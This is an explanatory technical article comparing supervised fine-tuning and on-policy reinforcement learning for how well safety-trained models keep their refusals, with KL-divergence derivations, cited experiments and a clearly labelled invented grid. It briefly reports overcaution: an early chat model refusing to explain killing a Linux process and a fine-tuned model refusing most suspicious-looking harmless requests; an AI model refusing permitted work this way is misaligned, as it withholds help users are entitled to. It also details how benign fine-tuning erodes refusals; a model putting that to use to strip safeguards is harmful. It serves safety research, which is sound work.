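# Does On-Policy Sampling Explain Why Reinforcement Learning Preserves Refusals? Matched Comparisons with Off-Policy Training

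## Refusals, forgetting and the two ways of training

A large language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws a token, appends it and repeats the process. Developers first train the model on a huge amount of text, which gives it no particular tendency to help users or refuse them. It learns the habits of an assistant in a second stage, called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides this stage into three methods. Instruction fine-tuning shows the model example answers. Preference fine-tuning, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards answers that people tend to prefer. The newest method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces human preference with an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct.

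Models learn to refuse mostly in two ways. Developers train them on harmful requests paired with answers that decline, and reward them for declining when they write their own answers to such requests. Meta, for instance, trained its 2023 model Llama-2-7b-Chat for safety with instruction tuning, followed by repeated rounds of RLHF on safety data. This training makes refusals very likely after certain kinds of request, but it doesn't give the model a fixed rule, and the boundary between what it refuses and what it answers can fall in odd places. Lambert reproduces an exchange in which an early chat model refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, saying that it is wrong to harm a living being.

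If a refusal is only a highly probable response, later training can make it less probable. Suppose a company takes a model that already refuses some requests (the starting model) and trains it further on arithmetic. The model gets better at arithmetic, but this training doesn't guarantee that it will still refuse what it refused before. The extent to which it does is called its refusal retention.

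### Forgetting, and the finding of 2023

Losing an old ability while learning a new one is an old trouble in neural networks, and researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, measure it with two numbers. The gain is the rise in accuracy on the trained task. The drop is the average fall on tasks that nobody trained:

$$\text{drop} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big[\text{accuracy of starting model on task } j - \text{accuracy of trained model on task } j\big]$$

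Their untrained tasks include two sets of safety prompts because fine-tuning often erodes safety. But if accuracy on one safety set falls by ten points and accuracy on five other tasks doesn't change, the average falls by less than two points. A small average drop is therefore weak evidence about refusals unless the safety results are also reported separately.

Forgetting here refers to a change in the model's behaviour. The weights may still hold most of what produced the refusals, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a little retraining can revive a forgotten behaviour. That offers little reassurance to someone deploying the model, because users are affected by how it behaves.

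Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that training on harmless data could weaken refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for a single pass over Alpaca or Dolly, two widely used datasets of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies, and GPT-4 rated each response for harm on a scale of 1 to 5. After training on Alpaca, the share of responses with the worst rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on Dolly did somewhat less damage to both models.

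Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations, but their experiment does not decide between them. The model may forget its safety training, or, because helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, training only on examples of compliance may make it more compliant in general. The second explanation seems more plausible for Alpaca than for arithmetic data. The study's measure also counts harmful answers rather than refusals, so it misses cases where a model tries to comply with a harmful request but does so badly. Qi and colleagues suspect this is why longer training did not always raise the harmfulness rate further. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse on the same data. All the runs used supervised fine-tuning, so the study does not show whether reinforcement learning would have had the same effect.

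### One question, two updates

We can see how the two kinds of training differ by following each through one update on the question "What is 17 × 6?"

Let $x$ be the question and $y$ a complete response. The model, with weights $\theta$, gives every possible response a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This distribution over responses is the policy. Suppose the starting model gets the question right about a quarter of the time, nearly always by writing "17 × 6 = 102", and gives wrong answers the rest of the time.

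Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs a target response. A teacher has written one: "10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 42, so the answer is 102." The model never writes anything during the update. The training program feeds it the question followed by the teacher's text, reads off the probability that the model gave to each token of that text, and computes the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x),$$

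where $y^*$ is the target. Over a whole data set the loss is the average of this quantity. If the model gave the teacher's exact wording a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9 (with natural logarithms). The program then works out in which direction each weight would have to move to make the target more probable, and moves all of them a small step that way.

The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the teacher's answer, so being able to answer correctly in its own words does not lower the model's loss. Since probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of the teacher's answer takes probability from other responses, including the model's own correct answer. This pressure continues even after the model is reliably right, and fades only as the probability of the teacher's answer approaches one.

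A policy-gradient update, the basic step of reinforcement learning for language models, starts instead with the model's own responses. Suppose the model writes four responses to the question, one right and three wrong. A program compares each with the correct answer, 102, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is called a verifiable reward.

The raw reward is not yet what the update uses. Each response gets an advantage, a weight that is positive if the response did better than expected and negative if it did worse. Algorithms differ mainly in how they decide what to expect. An older one, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced partly to save the cost of that network, uses the other responses to the same question as the yardstick:

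$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, while $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* 

(2026) gives the formula with exactly this kind of 1-or-0 reward. For the four responses the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.58. The loss is

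$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where the expectation is an average over responses that the model itself has sampled. The program treats those samples as fixed and adjusts only the probabilities the model gives them. The step makes the correct response more probable, wording and all, and the three wrong ones less so. Wrong responses that training pushes down in this way are negative examples, and SFT on correct answers has nothing corresponding to them. GRPO in its usual form applies one advantage to every token of a response, so a wrong answer with a sound first half goes down as a whole.

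When all four responses are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. *RePO* (2025) treats this as a limitation of GRPO, because the model then learns nothing from questions that are too easy or too hard. It also means that the reward changes the model less and less as the model masters a question, whereas SFT would keep training it towards the teacher's phrasing.

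GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* describes it, also discourages large changes to the model in two other ways. It clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, which removes the incentive to move far on one batch of samples, and it adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Lambert observes that many developers of reasoning models now turn the penalty off.

### Whose responses

The teacher's sentence was off-policy because the current model didn't write it, while the four sampled answers were on-policy. Lambert points out that people use "on-policy" in two senses. In reinforcement learning proper, data are on-policy only if the model in its current state produced them. In the literature on preference tuning, the term often also covers anything the same version of the model wrote, for instance just before the training run began.

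The strict sense of "on-policy" is the useful one for questions about forgetting. A response that the starting model wrote is on-policy only for the first update, because that update changes the model. Even ordinary reinforcement learning departs slightly from the strict sense when it makes more than one update per round of sampling. *DeepSeekMath* made only one, but Lambert gives one to four as common practice.

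It would be easy to conclude that SFT and reinforcement learning are different in kind. They are closer than that. *DeepSeekMath* puts both into one formula for the update:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} c_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The last factor is the direction in which the weights must move to make token $y_t$ more probable, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. The remaining choices are the source of the responses, $\mathcal{D}$, and the coefficient $c_t$ that multiplies this direction. SFT draws responses from a fixed data set and sets every coefficient to 1. GRPO samples them from the current policy and uses the rewards to determine each coefficient, which may be negative. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) singles out much the same two differences: where the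 samples come from and whether training uses negative examples.

The two choices can be made separately. A developer can sample answers from the starting model, throw away the wrong ones and run plain SFT on the rest. The reward then only filters the data, so no answer gets a negative weight in training.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

Neither loss mentions a harmful request. Refusals can change during arithmetic training only because the same weights produce both kinds of answer, and so it is natural to ask how far the policy as a whole has drifted. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

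$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. People often loosely call it a distance, but its value depends on the order of the distributions.

Take one harmful request and allow just two outcomes, refusing and complying. The starting model refuses with probability 0.99. After arithmetic training it refuses with probability 0.5. With the starting model first, the divergence is

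$$0.99\,\ln\frac{0.99}{0.5} + 0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{0.5} \approx 0.64,$$

and with the trained model first it is

$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} \approx 1.61.$$

Both lines measure the same change, but the second number is two and a half times the first because each sum weights the outcomes by the distribution that comes first. Complying has become fifty times as probable, and that outcome has a weight of 0.01 in the first sum and 0.5 in the second.

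Forward KL puts the fixed distribution first, and reverse KL puts the distribution being trained first. These terms cause a fair amount of confusion because the fixed distribution varies with the subject. In discussions of drift, it is the starting model, and the penalty in reinforcement learning is normally the reverse KL from that model or another reference. In discussions of a loss's target, the fixed distribution is an ideal policy for the new task. Lambert shows that, in this second usage, SFT minimises the forward KL and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL.

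KL also depends on the prompts used to measure it. A policy may change little on arithmetic questions and a lot on harmful requests, or the reverse, so KL measured on one set of prompts does not by itself show how much the policy changed on the other.

### Source or reward

In 2025, Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues independently trained models on new tasks with reinforcement learning and with SFT. Both groups found that reinforcement learning generally caused less forgetting than SFT for a comparable improvement on the task, and both concluded that on-policy data was the reason.

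The same problem arises in a narrower form with refusals. Suppose two training runs start from the same safety-trained model and end equally good at arithmetic, one through SFT on a teacher's solutions and the other through GRPO, but the GRPO model keeps more of its refusals. This could be because the model wrote its own training responses or because of how the reward entered the update. The distinction matters in practice because sampling fresh responses throughout training takes a lot of compute. If the source of the responses protects refusals, a developer could keep the simple SFT loss and train on fresh samples from the model. If the reward protects them, adding fresh samples to SFT would use the extra compute without preserving refusals.

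## How a matched comparison separates the causes

Replacing SFT on a teacher's solutions with GRPO changes much more than who writes the training text. Chen and colleagues list three differences: GRPO trains on the model's current outputs, it usually includes a KL penalty, and it multiplies each response's gradient by an advantage. There are others, and any of these differences could in principle explain why refusals survive one kind of training better than the other.

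| What changes | SFT on a teacher's solutions | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the responses | Another model or a person | The model in training |
| Staleness | Text stays fixed while the model moves | At most a few updates |
| Negative examples | None | Wrong answers lose probability |
| Weight on each response | Always 1 | The advantage |
| KL penalty | Usually none | Optional |
| Length and style | The teacher's | The model's own |
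| Distinct responses per question | Often one, repeated every epoch | A new group at each visit |
| Effective learning rate | Updates continue until the model matches the text | Updates shrink as the model masters the task |

The learning rate controls how much each update changes the weights, and a rate that changes the model only slightly under GRPO can change it a lot under SFT. AdamW, the optimiser in most of these experiments, rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. The total change in the weights then depends largely on how consistent the gradients are from batch to batch. In SFT, they may be fairly consistent because the model trains on thousands of solutions in one teacher's style.

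The amount of text differs too. For maths, Shenfeld and colleagues kept one correct teacher answer per question for SFT but sampled 64 answers per question for GRPO.

Style is harder to separate from authorship, because a model's own answers come in its own style. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) examines a very simple classifier with one-token outputs and finds that correct demonstrations can still cause forgetting if training also fits a task-specific style, because learning the preferred wording shifts the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. One could test this in a language model by rewording the teacher's solutions in the starting model's style and running SFT on each version.

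### The grid

Shenfeld and colleagues isolate two of the differences with four training methods.

| | With negative examples | Without negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | GRPO | 1–0 Reinforce |
| Offline | SimPO | SFT |

"Offline" means that the responses come from a fixed data set, here written by other models. 1–0 Reinforce samples fresh responses from the current model and gives correct ones a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0, which amounts to SFT on whatever the model gets right at that moment. SimPO takes a correct response $y_w$ and an incorrect one $y_l$, both from outside, and minimises

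$$-\log \sigma\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - 1\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the correct response becomes more probable relative to the incorrect one.

Suppose someone ran this grid on a safety-trained model, trained all four runs to the same arithmetic accuracy, and measured how often each model refused harmful requests. The refusal rates below are invented.

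| Invented refusal rates | With negative examples | Without |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 88% | 87% |
| Offline | 74% | 72% |

The effect of sampling is the average difference between the rows, and the effect of negative examples is the average difference between the columns:

$$\text{sampling} = \frac{(88-74)+(87-72)}{2} = 14.5 \qquad \text{negatives} = \frac{(88-87)+(74-72)}{2} = 1.5$$

The interaction measures whether the effect of negative examples depends on the kind of sampling:

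$$\text{interaction} = (88-87)-(74-72) = -1$$

Negative examples add one point on-policy and two points offline. A study with only GRPO and SFT would have found a gap of 16 points, the sum of the two main effects, but could not have shown how much each contributed.

The smaller effects may be noise. If each model were tested on 300 harmful requests, the standard error of either main effect would be about 2.3 points, so the sampling effect would be clearly distinguishable from noise, but the effect of negative examples would not. Results also vary between training runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found surprisingly large swings in safety scores after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. An effect of one or two points therefore needs several runs with different random seeds to be credible.

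Interactions can be far larger than in this example. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, ran a real two-by-two experiment on refusals, though with different factors. They fine-tuned models on three harmless tasks in succession and mixed in 500 safety examples. In some runs the model trained on the safe responses supplied with those examples (exposure). In others a penalty kept its token scores on them close to the starting model's (distillation). With neither, Mistral-7B complied with 69.6% of harmful requests. The figure was 1.0% with exposure, 46.7% with distillation and 7.1% with both. The interaction is therefore

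$$(7.1-46.7)-(1.0-69.6) = 29.0 \text{ points},$$

and a single number for "the effect of exposure" would conceal that it was 68.6 points alone and 39.6 alongside distillation. Llama-3-8B gave an interaction of 33.6 points, but part of that is a floor effect. Distillation alone had already brought harmful compliance down to 4.9%, so exposure had less than five points left to remove.

In the same experiment, exposure made Mistral refuse 66.4% of a set of harmless requests that look suspicious, up from 13.0% in the starting model. A model that refuses everything would score perfectly if only refusals of harmful requests were counted, so a comparison of refusal retention also needs to measure refusals of harmless requests.

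### What the grid leaves mixed together

Negative examples have little room to matter in the on-policy row, for a mathematical reason. For any constant $b$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always sum to one. Subtracting the average reward from every response is what makes some advantages negative, and by this identity it leaves the expected update for a question unchanged and only reduces the noise. Shenfeld and colleagues make the same point in their appendix. With fresh samples, then, GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce push the model in much the same direction on average, since making right answers more probable already makes wrong ones less so. The identity fails when the responses come from somewhere else. A negligible effect in the on-policy row would tell us little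 about what negative examples do offline.

The offline row is also flawed because SimPO differs from SFT in the shape of its loss as well as in its use of wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues chose SimPO because training was unstable when they simply raised the probability of good answers and lowered that of bad ones. Moving from the offline row to the on-policy row also changes both where the responses come from and how stale they are, so the grid can't separate the effects of these two changes.

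### The staleness ladder

Chen and colleagues' experiments can be arranged by how close the training responses are to the current model:

1. SFT on answers from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.
2. Self-SFT, on correct answers that the starting model wrote before training.
3. Iterative-SFT, on correct answers that the current model writes at the start of each epoch.
4. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run.
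5. GRPO itself, with fresh answers at every update.

Going from the larger model's answers to Self-SFT changes which model wrote the answers, while the loss stays the same and the data set is still fixed. It also changes the mix of questions, because Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per question from the starting model and kept all the correct ones. A question that the model gets right a quarter of the time has a 24% chance ($0.75^5$) of yielding no correct answer and dropping out, while an easy question can appear five times. The Self-SFT data is therefore weighted towards questions the model could already answer.

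Self-SFT and Iterative-SFT differ mainly in how stale their training answers become. With 12,000 training questions, one answer to each and batches of 128, an epoch takes about 94 updates, so no answer in Iterative-SFT would be older than that. In Self-SFT, the answers keep ageing until training ends. The number of updates also differed, because Chen and colleagues ran Self-SFT for two epochs but continued Iterative-SFT until its accuracy matched that of SFT on the larger model's answers. The number of distinct responses differed too, because each round of Iterative-SFT supplied new text.

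The saved GRPO answers were fresh for the model that wrote them, but a second model, whose weights have changed differently, now trains on them. Moving from Iterative-SFT to GRPO reduces staleness almost to zero, but it also adds negative examples, advantages and, in Chen and colleagues' default setup, a KL penalty. 1–0 Reinforce would be a cleaner last step because it keeps the SFT loss and changes only how fresh the samples are.

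### Filtering is already a use of reward

Most of the SFT runs also used a reward, applied as a filter on the training data. Chen and colleagues filtered both of their SFT data sets with the reward function that GRPO used, and Shenfeld and colleagues kept only answers from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o that matched the known solution. Such a filter gives accepted answers a weight of 1 and rejected answers a weight of 0, exactly as 1–0 Reinforce does.

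All four methods in the grid therefore use information about which answers are correct. The difference between the columns estimates the effect of adding negative weights, but no cell shows what happens without any reward. With a teacher's answers, leaving out the filter would provide that missing run. With the model's own fresh answers, the average update would be zero, because giving every sample a weight of 1 is the case $b = 1$ of the identity above. An on-policy run therefore needs some source of information about the task, such as a filter, an advantage or a teacher that grades the model's tokens.

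### What to hold equal

The easiest form of matching is to use the same prompts in every run, as Shenfeld and colleagues do. This rules out the possibility that one method was trained on questions closer to the safety data, but it doesn't address the 64-to-1 difference in responses.

Matching the number of updates removes another difference. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's ordinary fine-tuning took 936 updates per task and their runs with safety examples took 1,032, so they added a control that followed the longer procedure but excluded the safety examples in its batches from the loss. This control changed average harmful compliance by at most 3.3 points, far too little to explain their main results. Matching update counts is less informative when comparing SFT with GRPO, because GRPO learns nothing from groups whose responses all get the same score.

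A developer who needs a certain accuracy will care most about matching by task gain, which compares how many refusals each method loses at that accuracy. This often conflicts with matching by updates, because two runs with different learning rates rarely have both the same gain and the same number of updates. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish until all reached the same loss. Lower learning rates caused less forgetting, but at the low end halving the rate roughly doubled the number of steps. Models with the same loss can still differ. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) found that large and small steps led to qualitatively different models at the same SFT loss.

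The most demanding approach compares whole frontiers. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and plotted each one's accuracy on the new task against its accuracy on old ones. They then found the Pareto frontier, the models whose accuracy on one could not be improved without lowering accuracy on the other. They kept the models within two accuracy points of it and fitted a curve for each method. This compares the methods at their best if the search is wide enough. Their listed settings allow 80 combinations for SFT and ten for GRPO, which should favour SFT and so makes their finding against it harder to dismiss as poor tuning.

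### How a learning rate creates or hides a difference

In the invented example, both offline runs might have used a learning rate several times too high. If they learned arithmetic equally well at a lower rate but refused 86% and 85% of harmful requests instead of 74% and 72%, the sampling effect would fall from 14.5 points to 2. Most of the apparent benefit of on-policy data would then have come from the poorly chosen learning rate. A learning rate that is far too low can hide a real difference, because the offline models would keep nearly all their refusals as a result of learning hardly any arithmetic.

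A mistake like the first seems to have affected published results. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reran part of Chen and colleagues' study on two Llama models, training on MMLU (multiple-choice general knowledge questions) or IFEval (precise instructions about an answer's form). They compared GRPO with SFT, first using a high learning rate and large batches for SFT, then lowering both settings. Each cell below gives the gain on the trained task, then the drop on five other tasks, in percentage points.

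| Model and task | SFT, high rate | SFT, low rate | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

On MMLU with the larger model, lowering SFT's learning rate turned a 33-point drop into a slight improvement, at the same gain as GRPO. The high rate was $5 \times 10^{-5}$, ten times GRPO's. Joshi and colleagues took it from the training script that Chen and colleagues released, although the appendix to their paper gives $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for models of this size. The reruns did reproduce severe forgetting in SFT and little in GRPO.

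Chen and colleagues had tested a smaller learning rate, which reduced forgetting in Self-SFT but couldn't reach the same accuracy, even after ten epochs. Joshi and colleagues also cut the batch size from 128 to 16 or 32, which gives the model four to eight times as many updates per epoch. This may be why their runs with a low learning rate still learned. The two studies agree most about the 1B model, where GRPO keeps an advantage on MMLU in both gain and retention.

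The rule for choosing settings matters as much as the range. Most developers pick the run that scores best on the new task. Joshi and colleagues instead pick the run with the largest gain minus drop, or the largest gain among runs whose drop stays within a fixed limit. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions with SFT, choosing by the new task alone gave 2.2 more points of gain and 7.1 more points of forgetting.

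Some differences remain after careful tuning. Joshi and colleagues also tested self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method without a task reward, in which the model trains on its own answers with guidance from a copy of itself that is given the demonstration. On bar-exam questions, tuned SDFT gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4, while tuned SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. When forgetting was limited to three points, SDFT gained 18.5 and SFT only 7.3. On the refusal benchmark WildGuardTest, the score fell from 77.2 to 70.9 with SDFT and to 65.2 with SFT. After chemistry training, however, SFT scored higher, at 75.1 against 73.0 for SDFT, so neither method had a general advantage on refusals in these runs.

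These settings strongly affect refusals even when SFT is the only method used. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the Dolly data, the same pairing in which Qi and colleagues had found damage. Changing the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches combined in each update cut the rate of harmful responses from 15.96% to 4.62%, while scores for general helpfulness stayed similar. The paper counted a response as safe if it contained a stock refusal phrase. That measure is crude, but the 11-point drop is comparable to the whole sampling effect in the invented grid.

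No single setting is safe in every case. Kim and colleagues recommend larger batches, while the gentle runs of Joshi and colleagues used smaller ones. These findings may be compatible, since small batches seem to do harm mainly when the learning rate is high. But a lower rate can also make things worse. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), one epoch of training on reasoning data lowered Qwen3-14B-Base's IFEval score from 64.2% to 54.3% at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, and to 40.5% at $10^{-5}$. A second epoch at the lower rate barely helped. That model had no safety training to lose, but the result shows that a low learning rate does not guarantee a fair test of SFT.

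On-policy methods may have a good reputation partly because they are harder to misconfigure. *On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* compares SFT and GRPO on image classification over a range of learning rates and training lengths. GRPO forgot little throughout, while forgetting in SFT depended heavily on the settings. Joshi and colleagues likewise found that SDFT tolerated a wider range of learning rates than SFT, though it too forgot badly at the highest ones. If refusals follow the same pattern, a comparison at one learning rate will tend to overstate the on-policy method's advantage, and a comparison of two well-tuned runs will not show the protection that the on-policy method gives a developer who never measures refusals while tuning.

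## Why training on a model's own outputs might limit forgetting

If on-policy training forgets less even when researchers tune both methods well, something about learning from the model's own responses must keep the model from changing more than the task requires. Researchers have proposed several mathematical explanations. All of them simplify the model drastically and none includes a harmful request, so they can make it plausible that on-policy training protects refusals, but they can't establish that it does.

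### The nearest policy that solves the task

Most questions have many correct responses, and a model can score full marks however it divides its probability among them. Shenfeld and colleagues prove in a lemma that sampling responses from the starting model, discarding the wrong ones, and keeping the rest in their original proportions gives the division closest to that model.

Let $p$ be the starting model's distribution over a finite set of responses to one question, and let $S$ be the correct ones, with total probability $p(S)$. Discarding the wrong samples gives

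$$q^*(y) = \begin{cases} p(y)/p(S) & \text{if } y \in S,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Any distribution $q$ that puts all its probability on correct responses satisfies

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \text{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*) - \ln p(S).$$

The last term is the same for every such $q$, and the first is zero only when $q = q^*$. The filtered distribution is therefore the nearest all-correct one, if we measure KL with the new distribution first.

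In this example, a question has four possible responses, A to D, and the starting model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Response A is wrong and the other three are correct. The last column gives the KL divergence in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Policy | A (wrong) | B | C | D | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
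| Filtered | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Equal shares | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| D only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

Filtering produces a KL divergence of $-\ln 0.6 = 0.51$ nats from the original model. If a teacher happens to write D, and SFT runs until the model writes nothing else, the divergence is $-\ln 0.1 = 2.30$ nats. The additional 1.79 nats come from giving up B and C, which were just as correct, so they don't improve accuracy.

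For responses of realistic length the gap is far larger. Suppose the teacher's solution has 200 tokens and the starting model gives each token a probability of 0.8. A policy that wrote only this text would be about 45 nats from the starting model. Filtering would still move the policy only $-\ln p(S)$ nats, which depends on how often the model succeeds and not on how long its answers are. SFT pushes the model toward writing a single text for each question, though it never gets that far.

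Real models don't reach perfect accuracy either. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the KL into one part for the overall success rate, one for the proportions among correct responses and one for the proportions among wrong responses. The last two parts are zero if those proportions don't change. In the example, the nearest policy with 99% accuracy therefore gives A a probability of 0.01 and divides the remaining 0.99 among B, C and D in the original ratio of 3:2:1. Its KL from the original policy is 0.46 nats.

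### Whether policy gradient gets there

The lemma is about filtering, not about reinforcement learning. To connect the two, Shenfeld and colleagues describe policy gradient as a repetition of two operations. The first filters the current policy $\pi_t$ to obtain an all-correct distribution $q_t$. The second looks within the family of policies that the model can represent, $\Pi$, for the one that best fits $q_t$:

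$$q_t = \arg\min_{q \,\in\, P^*} \text{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_t), \qquad \pi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\pi \,\in\, \Pi} \text{KL}(q_t \,\|\, \pi),$$

where $P^*$ is the set of all-correct distributions. With a reward of 1 or 0, a policy-gradient step is one gradient step on the second problem, because wrong samples drop out of the sum and correct ones keep their current proportions. The theorem then states that policy gradient converges to

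$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \,\in\, P^* \cap\, \Pi} \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

the nearest perfect policy that the model can represent, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. No KL penalty appears anywhere in the argument. The closeness is supposed to come from sampling alone.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The reward must be binary, the set of responses finite and the family $\Pi$ convex, meaning that any blend of two policies in the family is also in it. The version in the appendix instead requires an exponential family with full support that contains a policy that is always correct. Taken literally, these requirements conflict, because a policy with full support gives wrong responses some probability, so the result makes sense only as a limit that training approaches. Shenfeld and colleagues concede that neural networks don't in general form such a family and that this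 may prevent exact convergence.

A further condition is that the second operation must be exact at every step, or its errors must add up to a finite total. Ordinary policy gradient takes small steps and doesn't satisfy this, even in the four-response example. If the model has one adjustable score per response, it can represent any distribution, and an exact policy-gradient step raises the score of each correct response in proportion to its current probability. B starts with three times the probability of D, so its score at first rises three times as fast, and the ratio between them grows. With very small steps, by the time accuracy reaches 99%, B has a probability of 0.74, C has 0.19 and D has 0.06. The KL is then 0.59 nats, compared with the minimum of 0.46. With unlimited training, all the probability would end up on B, and the KL would be 1.20 nats.

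Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove a general version of this for GRPO. If one correct response starts out more probable than another, the logarithm of their probability ratio is expected to rise at every update, in proportion to the difference between their probabilities. In a small simulated model with three correct outputs, probability concentrated on the output that started out most likely. When the outputs started equally likely, it still concentrated on one of them, determined by chance in sampling. Small groups make this worse. At its starting probability, response D would be missing from 59% of groups of five, the size Chen and colleagues used. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) likewise concludes that reinforcement learning disproportionately boosts correct responses that were already likely.

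Dymetman (2026) raises a different objection in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, pointing out that every all-correct policy earns the same expected reward. The plain objective therefore doesn't favour the filtered distribution over a policy that always writes D. Adding a KL penalty does favour it. With penalty strength $\beta$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, which preserves the ratio of 3:2:1 and tends to the filtered distribution as $\beta$ shrinks. The objection doesn't refute the theorem, because the theorem is about the path that training follows from its starting point, not about the objective. But the theorem doesn't examine that path closely enough. In the worked example, training goes somewhat past the nearest all-correct policy, though it stays much closer to the start than SFT on D does.

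### What fresh samples add

The lemma complicates the on-policy explanation. The filtered distribution consists of the starting model's correct responses, which are also the training data for Self-SFT. With unlimited samples, Self-SFT would therefore train the model toward the nearest all-correct policy, even though its data are off-policy after the first update. Yet Chen and colleagues found that Self-SFT caused far more forgetting than GRPO.

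Part of the answer may be that a few saved samples represent the filtered distribution poorly. Suppose Self-SFT saves one correct response to the question and trains until the model writes only that. It saves B half the time, C a third of the time and D a sixth of the time, so the average KL divergence from the original model is 1.52 nats, about three times that of the filtered distribution. Fresh sampling avoids this because it doesn't repeatedly train the model on one response. The learning rate may matter as well. Either way, the lemma alone can't explain why the responses should be fresh.

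Having the model write the responses is not enough to limit forgetting. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) analyses SDPO, a self-distillation method in which the model samples its own text but a teacher, a copy of the model with extra context, supplies the target for each token. It shows that this target drifts further from the starting model than the nearest policy with the same success rate. Sampling determines only where the training signal applies, so the teacher can still push the model away from its starting point.

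### One mode or two

Chen and colleagues explain the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning by the order of the KL that each minimises between the model and an ideal policy $\pi^*$: forward for SFT, reverse for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The reverse KL appears when we rewrite the reinforcement-learning objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0) = -\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) + \text{constant},$$

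where $\pi^*$ is the policy proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$.

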